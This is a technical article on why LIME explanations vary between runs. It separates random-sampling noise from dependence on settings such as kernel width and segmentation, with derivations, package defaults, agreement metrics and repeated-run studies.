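# Instability of LIME explanations under random sampling, kernel width and image segmentation

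## How LIME produces an explanation and which choices it leaves open

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is a method for explaining a single prediction of a machine-learning model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it for models too complex to read directly, such as neural networks and large collections of decision trees. LIME needs no access to the inside of such a model. It sends many randomly altered copies of one input to the model, collects the predictions, and fits a simple linear formula to them. The coefficients of that formula are the explanation: they rank words, image regions or table columns by their apparent influence on this one prediction. More than 21,000 papers had cited the method by January 2025, according to a survey of its variants by Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*

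Because LIME alters the input at random, two runs on the same prediction of the same model may return different lists of influential features. The lists may also differ because the user changed a setting between the runs, such as how quickly an altered copy's weight falls with its distance from the input. Knab and colleagues group both causes under one "stability issue", together with changes in the input and in the model itself. Separating the two causes helps anyone who has to decide what to do about conflicting explanations, since more computing time fixes differences due to random alteration but not those due to changed settings.

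### One run, step by step

A blog post included with LIME's official source code (version 0.2.0.1, reproduced on uithub) uses the example of a random forest, a vote among 500 decision trees, that classifies newsgroup posts as "atheism" or "Christianity". The forest gives one post a probability of 0.57 for atheism, and the user wants to know why.

LIME first needs *interpretable features*, which are units that a person can understand. For text, these are the distinct words it contains. For an image, they are *superpixels*, patches of similar and usually adjoining pixels that a segmentation algorithm produces beforehand. For a table, each column supplies one feature, which records whether a value lies in the same range as the input's value or, for a categorical column, whether the category is the same. LIME then describes each altered copy of the input as a list of zeros and ones, with a 1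 for each feature that the copy shares with the input, so the input itself is all ones.

Next, LIME draws its *perturbed samples*, the altered copies of the input. For text, the package randomly picks how many words to delete, from one to all of them, and then which ones. For images, it covers each superpixel independently with probability one half, using a *fill* that defaults to the superpixel's own mean colour. For tables, it draws a range for each column according to how often that range occurs in the training data, then draws a value inside the range. The black box receives each copy as an ordinary post, image or table row and returns a prediction.

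Copies close to the input should count for more than distant ones, and an exponential kernel sets the weights. In the form that Ribeiro and colleagues gave it,

$$\pi_i = \exp\left(-\frac{D_i^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $D_i$ is the distance between sample $i$ and the input, and $\sigma$ is the *kernel width*. An unaltered copy has weight 1. A small $\sigma$ makes the weights fall off quickly with distance, while a very large one leaves all samples with nearly equal weight.

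The last computation is a weighted regression. The package fits the *surrogate model*, the linear formula that stands in for the black box near this input, by minimising

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \pi_i \left( y_i - \beta_0 - \sum_{j=1}^{d} \beta_j z'_{ij} \right)^2 + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{d} \beta_j^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of perturbed samples, $d$ the number of interpretable features, $y_i$ the black box's prediction for sample $i$, and $z'_{ij}$ is 1 if sample $i$ keeps feature $j$ and 0 otherwise. The intercept is $\beta_0$, and $\beta_j$ is the coefficient shown to the user for feature $j$. The first term is the weighted squared error. The second term makes this a *ridge* regression, which pulls the coefficients towards zero; the package sets $\lambda = 1$. The pull is negligible with thousands of samples of moderate weight, but becomes noticeable when the kernel is so narrow that the weights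 add up to very little.

The package keeps only as many features as the user requests and refits the regression on those. If the user requests six or fewer, the code adds features one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improves the fit. For seven or more, it fits all features at once and keeps those with the largest coefficients. A request for five features can therefore return a different set from the first five in a request for ten, even on identical samples.

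In the newsgroup example, the coefficients for atheism include 0.14 for the word "Host" and 0.12 for "NNTP", both remnants of the email header. The surrogate therefore predicts that deleting the two words lowers the probability to 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31. According to the blog post, the forest's prediction after the deletion is close to that. This is a good result for one deletion on one post. Users will also read each coefficient this way, as the change in the prediction when a feature is removed.

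### The defaults of the official package

The equations leave almost all the choices that matter in practice to the implementation. The LIME package's documentation lists its default settings, and the source code shows the details of the sampling.

| Setting | Tables | Images | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed samples | 5,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Interpretable features | same quartile range (or category) as the input, one per column | superpixels | distinct words |
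| How a sample arises | range drawn at its training frequency, then a value inside it | each superpixel on or off with probability ½ | random number of words deleted |
| Distance | Euclidean | cosine | cosine, multiplied by 100 |
| Kernel width | 0.75 × √(number of columns) | 0.25 | 25 |
| Features kept | 10 | all | 10 |
| Regression | ridge, λ = 1 | ridge, λ = 1 | ridge, λ = 1 |

The quartile ranges split each numerical column at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the training data. The kernel width for text is 100 times the width for images, but the two have the same effect because the text module multiplies its distances by 100 before it applies the kernel.

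By default, LIME's table sampler draws quartile ranges for each numerical column independently, at their training frequencies, so the samples do not gather around the input and can combine values that never occur together in real data. Descriptions of the sampler often get this wrong. The documentation mentions a normal distribution centred on the mean of each column, and an option, `sample_around_instance`, that centres it on the input. In the code of the table module, of which Hugging Face hosts a copy, both apply only to numerical columns, and only if the user turns the quartile ranges off.

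By default, LIME's neighbourhood of a row in a purely numerical table is close to the whole training distribution with its columns shuffled, because the kernel weights differ little between near and distant samples. The squared distance is the number of columns in which a sample falls outside the input's range. A typical sample differs in three quarters of the columns, since only one range in four matches, and has a weight of about 0.51. A sample that differs in every column still has a weight of exp(−0.89), or about 0.41.

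Images have a different problem, because the sampler almost never produces samples close to the original. Switching off half the superpixels gives a cosine distance of about 0.29 and a weight of about 0.50, while switching off only a tenth gives a weight of 0.98. But the sampler keeps each superpixel with probability one half, so in an image with 50 superpixels, the chance that a sample keeps 45 or more is about two in a billion. The kernel can only reweight the samples drawn, so a user who narrows it to get a more local explanation mostly discards samples and gains no near ones. The text sampler produces near samples more often because it draws the number of deletions uniformly. For a post of 50 distinct words, one sample in ten deletes five words or fewer.

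These details are specific to the package. For the published method, Ribeiro and colleagues proposed Euclidean distance for images, a grey fill, and a different regression, in which the Lasso (a regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero) selects the features and ordinary least squares then sets their weights. The package also takes the square root of the published kernel, giving exp(−D²/2σ²), so a width of 0.25 in the code corresponds to about 0.35 in the paper's formula. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) warns that a method's theoretical properties can get lost in its implementation, and uses LIME as its worked example of a method that needs such discrepancies documented.

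DIANNA's *lime_image* module, a wrapper around the same LIME code, has a default kernel width of 25 for images, a hundred times the official value. Its *lime_tabular* module also defaults to 25. Cosine distances between these lists of zeros and ones never exceed 1, so if the wrapper passes 25 on unchanged, every image sample has a weight above 0.999 and the explanation is no longer local. Two papers that both report "LIME with default settings" may therefore have run rather different procedures.

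The official defaults seem settled, if only through inactivity. The repository last changed in July 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Lime* page as synchronised in May 2025. But nobody has shown that the defaults are right, and the open work on the project's roadmap still includes finding better ways to sample around a data point and alternatives to cutting columns into ranges.

### Where chance enters and where a setting enters

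Random numbers affect a run in three places. The first is the choice of which words, superpixels or ranges each perturbed sample keeps. The second, for tables, is the choice of values inside the ranges. Two samples with the same zeros and ones can contain different numbers and so receive different predictions, and the surrogate can only treat the difference as noise. The third, for images, is the segmentation. Unless the user supplies a seed (the starting number of a random-number generator), the package picks one at random below 1,000 and passes it to Quickshift, its default segmentation algorithm. According to scikit-image's *skimage 0.17.2* reference, Quickshift uses the seed only to break ties, so its effect may be small. LIME passes the seed only if the installed version of scikit-image accepts an argument of that name, so the same script can behave differently on two machines.

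*Seed instability* means the differences between explanations that come only from drawing new random samples, with every setting fixed. The package's own test suite relies on it. One test explains the same newsgroup post twice with the same seed and requires identical outputs; another uses two different seeds and requires the outputs to differ. A difference in the last decimal place would pass the second test, so it doesn't show how large the effect is. The kernel gives distant samples little weight, which limits the damage they do but also leaves fewer samples that count, and this by itself makes the coefficients noisier. Ribeiro and colleagues expected seed instability to be small and called the method "fairly robust to sampling noise" because of this weighting, but their reasoning leaves out the noise it adds.

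Fixing the random seed makes an explanation repeatable but no more reliable, because it only reproduces one of the many samples LIME could have drawn. The code sets the seed when the user creates the explainer object, not at each explanation. A second call on the same object therefore continues the same stream of random numbers and generally gives a different explanation from the first.

*Setting dependence* means differences that come from a changed setting and would remain with unlimited samples. The user, or whoever chose the defaults, decides on

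- the ranges into which a numerical column falls, or whether to use ranges at all;
- the segmentation algorithm and its parameters (SLIC is a common alternative to Quickshift), and the fill;
- the distance and the kernel width;
- the number of features to keep, the rule for selecting them, and the type of regression.

The number of samples is also a setting, but if we ignore the small ridge penalty, it affects only how noisy the coefficients are, not the values they converge to. For fixed settings, those values are the *limit explanation*, which Garreau (2020) analysed mathematically for tabular data in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*.

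A model with a single input column shows both effects in numbers. Suppose the model computes $f(x) = x^3 - x$, the column has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the input to explain is $x = 0$, and the user has switched the ranges off. The samples then follow a normal distribution, and the kernel weights turn it into a narrower one with variance $s^2 = \sigma^2/(1+\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma$ is the width as the package defines it. With unlimited samples the surrogate's slope is

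$$\beta = \frac{E[x f(x)]}{E[x^2]} = \frac{3s^4 - s^2}{s^2} = 3s^2 - 1$$

A kernel width of 0.3 gives a slope of −0.75, so the column appears to lower the prediction. A width of 2 gives +1.4, so the column appears to raise it. The package's default width for one column, 0.75, gives +0.08. The true slope of $f$ at zero is −1. The three estimates contain no sampling noise, so drawing more samples would not bring them closer together.

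With the width fixed at 0.75, the slope still varies with the random samples. With 5,000 samples, it varies around 0.08 with a standard deviation of about 0.01, so its sign stays positive from run to run. With 100 samples, the standard deviation is about 0.08, and roughly one run in six returns a negative slope. Quadrupling the number of samples halves the standard deviation, but the slope converges to +0.08, which has the wrong sign as a description of the model at that point.

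This contrived function shows that a change in kernel width can reverse a coefficient, but not how often this happens with real models. The documentation of ELI5, an alternative implementation of LIME, warns that neighbourhoods of different sizes can give opposite explanations.

The segmentation seed is random, but for practical purposes it belongs with the settings. The package draws it once per explanation, before sampling begins, and the superpixels then stay fixed, so more samples cannot average out its effect. An experiment that measures seed instability on images therefore has to hold the segmentation constant.

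### Measures of agreement

Studies of instability need a number for how far two explanations agree, and they do not all use the same one.

The *Jaccard index* of two sets of selected features is the number of features they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two top-five lists that share three features contain seven different features in total, so they score 3/7, or about 0.43. Identical sets score 1 and sets with no shared features score 0. The index does not depend on the order of the features or the signs of their coefficients, so two runs that select the same five features score 1 even if a feature raises the prediction in one run and lowers it in the other.

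A Jaccard score means little without knowing what score chance alone would produce. Two random choices of 20 features out of 50 share 8 on average and contain 32 different features between them, so unrelated explanations would score about 8/32 = 0.25. This chance level depends heavily on the number of available features. If a table has only ten columns, two random top-five lists share three or more features half the time, so the 3/7 above would be no evidence of agreement. With 50 columns, that much overlap occurs by chance in about one pair in 200.

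*Spearman correlation* compares two complete rankings of the same $n$ features. With $\delta_j$ as the difference between the two ranks of feature $j$,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_j \delta_j^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

If one run ranks five features 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and another ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, the squared differences add up to 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. ρ is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed orders, and 0 on average for unrelated ones. A swap at the bottom of the list lowers ρ as much as one at the top. This can make LIME look less stable than users would find it, because features with coefficients near zero often change places between runs, and users rarely read that far down the list.

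*Kendall's W* extends the idea to any number of rankings at once, which suits experiments that repeat one explanation many times. For $m$ runs and $n$ features, add up the ranks that each feature receives, and let $S$ be the sum of squared deviations of these totals from their mean. Then

$$W = \frac{12\,S}{m^2(n^3-n)}$$

Suppose three runs rank features A, B and C as 1-2-3, 1-3-2 and 2-1-3. The totals are 4, 6 and 8, so $S$ is 8 and W = 96/216, or about 0.44. Perfect agreement gives 1. Random rankings give 1/m on average, which is 0.33 for three runs, so 0.44 is barely better than chance. With 100 runs the chance level drops to 0.01, so a W from three runs is not comparable with a W from 100.

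*R²* measures the *local fidelity* of one explanation, which is how closely the surrogate reproduces the black box on the weighted samples. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the surrogate's weighted squared error to the weighted squared deviation of the black box's predictions from their mean. For example, suppose the model returns 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 for four equally weighted samples, and the surrogate returns 0.3, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.7. The squared errors sum to 0.04 and the squared deviations to 0.20, so R² is 1 − 0.04/0.20 = 0.8.

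The package returns this figure with every explanation, but computes it on the same samples it used to fit the surrogate, which overstates the fit when there are few samples. The formula also includes the kernel weights, so changing the width changes the region over which R² measures the fit. A higher value at another width therefore does not necessarily mean that the surrogate approximates the model better near the input. A high R² also does not guarantee that the next run will produce a similar explanation. If two features are nearly always kept or dropped together in the samples that carry most of the weight, the regression can shift credit from one to the other with almost no loss of fit.

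## Mathematical analysis of what LIME converges to and how fast

LIME fits a weighted regression to random samples, so for fixed settings, the values its coefficients converge to as the number of samples grows can be derived mathematically. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) began this line of work in *Explaining the Explainer*, which analyzes a modified LIME for tabular data when the black-box model is linear. LIME's coefficients were proportional to the model's slopes, as one would hope, but some parameter choices made LIME miss important features.

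Three later analyses stay closer to the official package and allow almost any black-box model. Garreau covers tabular data, *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2021) covers text, and *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) covers images. All three omit the ridge penalty and feature selection. In each, ν denotes the kernel width as the package defines it, with the text module's factor of 100 divided out.

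### The limit explanation

Let $Z$ be the matrix with one row $(1, z'_{i1}, \dots, z'_{id})$ per perturbed sample, $W$ the diagonal matrix of kernel weights and $y$ the list of predictions. Without the ridge penalty, the coefficients from $n$ samples are

$$\hat\beta_n = \left(\tfrac{1}{n} Z^\top W Z\right)^{-1} \left(\tfrac{1}{n} Z^\top W y\right)$$

Each entry in the two brackets is an average over independent samples, so it converges to its expected value as $n$ grows. The coefficients therefore converge to the limit explanation $\beta = \Sigma^{-1}\Gamma$, where $\Sigma$ and $\Gamma$ are the expected values of the two brackets.

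$\Sigma$ depends only on the sampler, the number of features and the width. The black box $f$ affects the limit explanation only through $\Gamma$, whose $d+1$ entries are the model's weighted average prediction and, for each feature, a weighted average over the samples that keep it. Two models that agree on those averages therefore have the same limit explanation. The limit explanation of a sum of models is the sum of their limit explanations, so a random forest's limit explanation is the average of its trees' limit explanations, including any artefacts that single trees produce.

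The formula is simplest for tables, because the sampler treats columns independently and the kernel weight is a product of one factor per column. With $p$ equally likely ranges per column, Garreau's result rearranges to

$$\beta_j = \frac{pc}{pc-1}\Big(E_\pi[f \mid z_j = 1] - E_\pi[f]\Big), \qquad c = \frac{1}{p} + \Big(1-\frac{1}{p}\Big)e^{-1/(2\nu^2)}$$

where $E_\pi$ is an average that uses the kernel weights. The factor in front turns the bracket into $E_\pi[f \mid z_j=1] - E_\pi[f \mid z_j=0]$. So the coefficient of "age between 30 and 42" is the weighted average prediction for samples in that age range, minus the weighted average for samples outside it, while all the other columns vary at random.

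The input's exact values do not appear in this formula. Two loan applicants whose values fall in the same range in every column have the same limit explanation, even if the model accepts one and rejects the other. A small change that moves one value across a range boundary can alter the whole explanation.

The choice of ranges can give a feature a coefficient of zero even when the model uses it. For a linear model with slope $\lambda_j$ in column $j$, the coefficient is $\lambda_j$ times the gap between the mean value in the input's range and the average of the means in the other ranges. Suppose a column's values spread evenly from −10 to 10 and the input value is 1. With four ranges, the input falls between 0 and 5, where the mean is 2.5, and the other three means average −0.83, so the coefficient is 3.3$\lambda_j$. With five ranges, the input falls between −2 and 2, where the mean is 0,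 and the other four means also average 0, so the coefficient is zero whatever the slope. Garreau ran this comparison on a linear model with ten such columns, 100 times for each number of ranges. Moving from four ranges to five brought all ten coefficients close to zero, as the formula predicts. The kernel width has no effect on the limit coefficients in this case.

For images the cosine weight does not split into one factor per superpixel, and the constants are more complicated. The result of Garreau and Mardaoui rearranges to

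$$\beta_j = \frac{E[\pi z_j f]}{\alpha_1 - \alpha_2} - K$$

Here $\pi$ is the kernel weight of a random sample, and $K$ is the same for every superpixel. The ranking therefore depends only on $E[\pi z_j f]$, which is large when the model gives high predictions to the samples that keep superpixel $j$. With the three averages $\alpha_0 = E[\pi]$, $\alpha_1 = E[\pi z_1]$ and $\alpha_2 = E[\pi z_1 z_2]$, which depend only on $d$ and ν, the shared term is

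$$K = \frac{1}{C}\left(\alpha_1 E[\pi f] + \frac{\alpha_0\alpha_2 - \alpha_1^2}{\alpha_1 - \alpha_2}\sum_{k=1}^{d} E[\pi z_k f]\right), \qquad C = \alpha_0\big(\alpha_1 + (d-1)\alpha_2\big) - d\,\alpha_1^2$$

Text has a formula of the same shape. Its averages take different values, because the text sampler first draws how many words to delete.

### Reading the image formula at large widths

When ν is very large, every sample has a weight of 1 and the image formula collapses to something readable. Each $z_j$ is then a fair coin, independent of the others, with mean ½ and variance ¼. In a regression on uncorrelated features, each slope is the covariance of that feature with the outcome divided by the feature's variance, so

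$$\beta_j = \frac{E[z_j f] - \tfrac12 E[f]}{1/4} = 4\Big(\tfrac12 E[f \mid z_j=1] - \tfrac12 E[f]\Big) = 2\Big(E[f \mid z_j = 1] - E[f]\Big)$$

The overall average $E[f]$ lies halfway between the average with superpixel $j$ on and the average with it off, so the coefficient also equals $E[f \mid z_j=1] - E[f \mid z_j=0]$. This is the average prediction when superpixel $j$ is visible minus the average when it is covered, taken over many copies of the image, each with a random half covered.

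That quantity differs from the change in the prediction when someone removes only patch $j$ from the original image. Suppose a classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 if at least one of two eye patches is visible, and 0.1 if neither is. With the left eye visible, the average prediction is 0.9. With the left eye covered, the right eye is visible half the time, so the average is 0.5. Each eye therefore gets a coefficient of 0.4, although covering only one eye in the full image leaves the prediction at 0.9.

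Game theorists call this quantity the *Banzhaf value*, a player's contribution to a coalition, averaged over all coalitions of the other players. *Kernel Banzhaf* (Liu, Witter and colleagues, 2024) proves that a regression that weights all on-off patterns equally returns exactly these values. The paper does not connect this result to LIME, but its regression has the same slopes as image LIME at large kernel widths. The regression has no intercept, but this does not change the slopes because the paper codes each feature as plus or minus one half.

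In the text version of LIME, a word's coefficient at large kernel widths is, up to a constant factor and small errors, the average prediction when that word is present minus the typical average when some other word is present. The coefficient compares words with one another because a sample that keeps one word has probably had few deletions and so keeps most of the others too.

### The default weight for images

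Under the cosine distance, a sample's weight depends only on the share $t$ of superpixels that are off:

$$\psi(t) = \exp\left(-\frac{(1-\sqrt{1-t})^2}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

At the default ν = 0.25 the values are as follows.

| Share of superpixels off | Weight |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.98 |
| 25% | 0.87 |
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 75% | 0.14 |
| 90% | 0.02 |
| 100% | 0.0003 |

Very few samples fall near the ends of the range. With 50 superpixels, about 95% of samples have between 36% and 64% of them turned off, and their weights run from 0.73 down to 0.28. The formula implies that the kernel lowers the average share of superpixels turned off only slightly, from 50% to about 48%. The large-width formula should therefore describe default image LIME fairly well, at least for images with many superpixels.

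The uneven weights also reduce precision only slightly. For 50 superpixels, 1,000 samples with default weights are about as informative as 950 equally weighted ones. In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) attribute LIME's instability to vanishing weights, but they compute the weights from Euclidean distance. For 20 superpixels with half of them off, this gives a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰, while the LIME package's cosine formula gives 0.50.

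### Sample sizes that guarantee convergence

Garreau and Mardaoui's theorem for images gives a number of samples that is certain to be enough. It assumes that the superpixels and the fill are fixed, that the regression has no ridge penalty, and that the model's output never exceeds some constant $M$ in size ($M = 1$ for a probability). Choose a tolerance $\epsilon$ and a failure probability $\eta$. If

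$$n \ge \max\left(2^{15} d^4 e^{2/\nu^2},\; \frac{2^{21} d^7 \max(M, M^2)\, e^{4/\nu^2}}{\epsilon^2}\right)\log\frac{8d}{\eta}$$

then the distance between the computed coefficients and the limit explanation is below $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\eta$. The required number grows as the seventh power of the number of superpixels and exponentially in $1/\nu^2$.

For 50 superpixels, the default width, a tolerance of 0.1 and a failure probability of 5%, the theorem requires about 10⁴⁹ samples, while the package draws 1,000. The theorem's figure is far more than LIME needs. An image with 50 superpixels has only 2⁵⁰ on-off patterns, about 10¹⁵, and querying the model once on each would give the limit explanation exactly, with about 10³⁴ times fewer queries.

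The excess comes from the proof, which must cover every bounded model and combines several worst-case bounds. To control the inverse of $\Sigma$, it replaces every kernel weight with the smallest possible one, 0.0003, which belongs to an image with every superpixel off. Such an image occurs once in 10¹⁵ draws. The proof then multiplies its separate bounds to get an error of at most a constant times $d^{3.5}e^{2/\nu^2}/\sqrt{n}$, and solving for $n$ squares every other factor. Garreau and Mardaoui see little hope of improving the rate with this technique, because one of the factors they bound, the size of the inverse of $\Sigma$, does grow in proportion to $d$.

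The theorems for tables and text have the same structure.

| | Tables | Images | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth with the number of features | $d^7$ | $d^7$ | $d^9$ |
| Factor from the width | $e^{2/\nu^2}/c^{4d}$ | $e^{4/\nu^2}$ | $e^{10/\nu^2}$ |
| That factor at the default width | about 20 (ten columns) | 6 × 10²⁷ | 3 × 10⁶⁹ |
| Further factor | $p^8$, or 65,536 for quartiles | none | none |

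Garreau considers the tabular theorem satisfactory at the default width, because the exponential term is harmless there. But the other constants are so large that, for ten columns and the same tolerance and failure probability as above, the theorem requires about 3 × 10²⁰ samples. Mardaoui and Garreau state that long documents or narrow kernels would make the required number "unreasonably large".

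Leaving out the ridge penalty matters most when the kernel is narrow. Garreau states that the tabular coefficients go to zero as the width shrinks. They do in the plotted runs, but those runs used the package's default penalty. With a single column, the tabular formula gives the same difference between two means at every width, so the penalty probably causes the zeros in those runs.

In practice, LIME converges with far fewer samples than the theorems require. Mardaoui and Garreau ran LIME 100 times, with its default 5,000 samples, on a small decision tree's prediction for a Yelp review of 35 distinct words. The coefficients clustered around the values predicted by the theory. Garreau and Mardaoui found the same in five repetitions on a handwritten digit with a linear model. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) applies the text theorem to a classifier built on attention, the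 mechanism language models use to weigh words against one another, and reports a very good match with default LIME. All of these models are simple enough to have a closed-form answer, so the agreement is better evidence that the formulas are correct than of how noisy LIME would be on a large network.

A much smaller guarantee exists for the equal-weights case. Liu and colleagues show that a number of samples proportional to

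$$d\log\frac{d}{\delta} + \frac{d}{\delta\epsilon}$$

keeps the squared error below $\epsilon\gamma\|\phi\|^2$ with probability $1-\delta$, where $\phi$ is the list of Banzhaf values and $\gamma$ is the squared misfit of the linear formula relative to the squared size of its fitted part. The requirement is close to linear in $d$. In their experiments on eight datasets with between 8 and 241 features, 20 model evaluations per feature gave a median error of at most 3.5% of the length of $\phi$. Their sampler follows each random pattern with its exact opposite, which reduces the noise and which LIME does not do, so LIME would need somewhat more.

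The factor $\gamma$ has no counterpart in the LIME theorems. If the model is exactly linear in the features, $\gamma$ is zero and so is the error.

### Misfit as the source of seed instability

When LIME explains an image or text classifier, the residuals of its regression consist entirely of misfit, the part of the classifier's behaviour that a linear formula cannot reproduce. They contain no measurement noise, which is what most statistics courses take the error term to represent, because a trained classifier normally returns the same probability each time it receives the same altered image or text.

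A mismatch between the linear surrogate and the black box is enough to make LIME's coefficients vary from one random sample to another. Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014), in *Models as Approximations, Part I*, attribute this kind of variability to a "conspiracy" between nonlinearity and random inputs, which makes the slopes vary even when the response contains no error. *Models as Approximations II* (2016) extends the result to every type of regression, so replacing LIME's linear surrogate with another kind removes this variability only if the new surrogate fits the black box exactly.

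For images with equal weights the mechanism fits in one line. Let $r_i$ be the misfit on sample $i$, that is, the model's prediction minus the limit surrogate's. Then, for large $n$,

$$\hat\beta_j - \beta_j \approx \frac{4}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(z'_{ij} - \tfrac12\right) r_i$$

Each sample shifts the estimate of coefficient $j$ by an amount proportional to the sample's misfit, in a direction that depends on whether superpixel $j$ is on. These shifts cancel exactly over all $2^d$ patterns, but a run of 1,000 samples includes only some of the patterns, which leaves an error that changes with the random seed. If the misfit has standard deviation $s$, the coefficient has a standard error of $2s/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ samples.

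When every $r_i$ is zero, the sum is zero whichever samples are drawn. A model that is linear in the on-off features therefore gives almost identical coefficients on every run, and once there are enough samples to determine the regression, more would add nothing. The small differences between runs come from the ridge penalty, which at 1,000 samples and default weights shrinks the coefficients by just under 1%, with the exact amount varying slightly from run to run.

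The condition is that the model is linear in LIME's features, and a model that is linear in its own inputs may not meet it. For tabular data, the values LIME draws inside each range still add noise, and Garreau's 100 runs on linear models show some spread. The linear text models that Mardaoui and Garreau study take rescaled word counts as input, and deleting one word rescales the counts of all the others.

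Misfit also explains part of the dependence on kernel width. Buja and colleagues point out that when the true relation is curved, the slopes of the best-fitting line depend on the distribution of the inputs. In LIME, the sampler and the kernel together determine that distribution. For a linear image model, the limit explanation does not depend on ν at all, because a straight line has the same slope everywhere. When the model is curved, changing the width changes the best-fitting line, and more samples only make the estimate of that line more precise.

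### How often two features change places

Users mostly look at the order of the features, so it helps to convert a standard error into the probability that two features swap order. As a hypothetical example, suppose two superpixels have limit coefficients of 0.030 and 0.025, LIME draws 1,000 equally weighted samples, and the misfit has a standard deviation of 0.15. If the model's predictions have a standard deviation of 0.20, that misfit corresponds to an R² of about 0.44.

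Each coefficient has a standard error of 2 × 0.15/√1000, or 0.0095. If the size of the misfit is unrelated to whether the two superpixels are in the same state, the errors of the two coefficients are uncorrelated, and their difference has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{8 s^2}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{8 \times 0.15^2}{1000}} \approx 0.0134$$

The true difference is 0.005, or 0.37 standard errors. A normally distributed value falls more than 0.37 standard deviations below its mean about 35% of the time, so roughly one run in three ranks the two superpixels in the wrong order.

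Bringing that down to 5% requires the true difference to equal 1.645 standard errors. The standard error must then be 0.00304, which gives

$$n = \frac{8 \times 0.15^2}{0.00304^2} \approx 19{,}500$$

That is almost 20 times the package's default for images, and it only settles the order of two patches that differ by half a percentage point.

The required number of samples is inversely proportional to the square of the gap between the coefficients. If the coefficients were 0.10 and 0.05, with everything else unchanged, LIME with 1,000 samples would reverse their order in about one run in 10,000. This seed instability therefore mostly affects features with similar coefficients, and a top-five list can change between runs because the fifth and sixth features are close. The required number is also proportional to the square of the surrogate's residual standard deviation, so halving that deviation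 cuts the number of samples to a quarter.

### Segmentation and kernel width as given inputs

The theorems take as fixed the user's choices that affect the limit explanation. The image analysis takes the superpixels as given, and no result relates the limit explanations under two different segmentations.

A linear image model shows why that matters even without any misfit. Garreau and Mardaoui prove that each coefficient is then

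$$\beta_j = \sum_{u \in J_j} \lambda_u\,(\xi_u - \bar\xi_u)$$

where $J_j$ is the set of pixels in superpixel $j$, $\lambda_u$ the model's coefficient for pixel $u$, $\xi_u$ the pixel's value and $\bar\xi_u$ its value in the fill. Suppose the fill is black, one patch has a coefficient of 0.10, and three small neighbouring patches have 0.05 each. The first patch leads the ranking. A coarser segmentation that merges the three neighbours gives the merged patch 0.15, and it now leads. The model is linear, the sampling noise is close to zero, and both explanations are correct sums over their own regions. Garreau and Mardaoui's results for a simple shape detector also depend on how many superpixels the shape crosses.

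The concentration theorem holds at every kernel width, so it does not help in choosing one. Garreau finds the default for tabular data satisfactory because it is well above the narrow widths at which the coefficients behave erratically. Mardaoui and Garreau are less satisfied with the default for text, and know of "no principled way of choosing" the width.

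## Experiments that repeat the same explanation with new random samples

Ribeiro and colleagues called LIME "fairly robust to sampling noise" but offered no measurement of this. It is easy to measure by running LIME several times with different random seeds, keeping the model, the input and all other settings fixed, and comparing the explanations.

Several groups have since repeated LIME explanations with new random samples. Their results range from near-perfect agreement between runs to almost none, partly because the inputs and models differ and partly because some studies compare the features LIME selects, while others compare the features' order or coefficients.

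### Which features come back

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, began with artificial data whose structure they knew. They generated points with eight features and divided the points into six regions with a decision tree that splits on the first three features. In each region, three of the eight features determine the label through a linear rule with coefficients of 1. They trained a random forest on these data, took one point from each region, ran LIME 100 times on each and recorded the top three features each time.

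Different runs selected different features. Zhang and colleagues give the selection frequencies as bar charts, with no summary score, so the experiment shows that seed instability exists without putting a size on it. (As printed, their rule would also give every point the same label, because inputs between 0 and 1 cannot produce a negative sum with coefficients of 0 and 1. The appendix divides a four-feature version of the data into quadrants, so they probably centred the inputs on zero.)

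On real data, the amount of variation depended on the input. For a classifier that separates newsgroup posts about electronics from posts about cryptography, with 92% test accuracy, 100 runs on one post kept returning "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom". For a classifier of atheist and Christian posts, the top six words changed between runs. Zhang and colleagues had no access to the model behind COMPAS, a commercial score for a defendant's risk of reoffending, so they trained a random forest to imitate its risk labels and ran LIME 50 times on each of two defendants. The same five features came up consistently for both: juvenile felony count, number of prior offences, days in jail, race and age.

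The paper's method section also lists sample size as a setting to vary, but the results cover only the spread of the sampling distribution. The paper therefore does not show how many samples would have made the unstable selections stable.

Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, turned this kind of comparison into a score, the *Variables Stability Index* (VSI). Run LIME $m$ times and keep $p$ features each time. For every pair of runs, count the features that both selected and divide by $p$. The VSI is the average over all pairs, usually multiplied by 100:

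$$\text{VSI} = \frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{a<b}\frac{|F_a \cap F_b|}{p}$$

where $F_a$ is the set of features from run $a$. Suppose two runs on a loan application select income, age and debt, and a third selects income, age and region. The three pairs share 3, 2 and 2 features, so the VSI is (1 + 2/3 + 2/3)/3 = 0.78, or 78. The average Jaccard index for the same runs is only 0.67, because it divides by the size of the union and not by the length of the list.

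If LIME picked $p$ features at random out of $P$, two runs would share a fraction $p/P$ of their lists on average, so the VSI expected by chance is $100p/P$. A VSI of 50 is therefore well above chance when LIME selects five features out of 100, but no better than chance when it selects five out of ten.

This matters for the widest recent use of the VSI, in *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (Yaacov, Blake and Chockler, 2026). They studied models that predict the outcome of a business process, such as a loan application, from the events recorded so far. They sampled 10 cases from each of 22 datasets and ran LIME on every case with 10 seeds. For each run, they added events in the order LIME ranked them until the chosen events were enough to fix the prediction. They then computed the VSI on these sets of events rather than on LIME's top lists.

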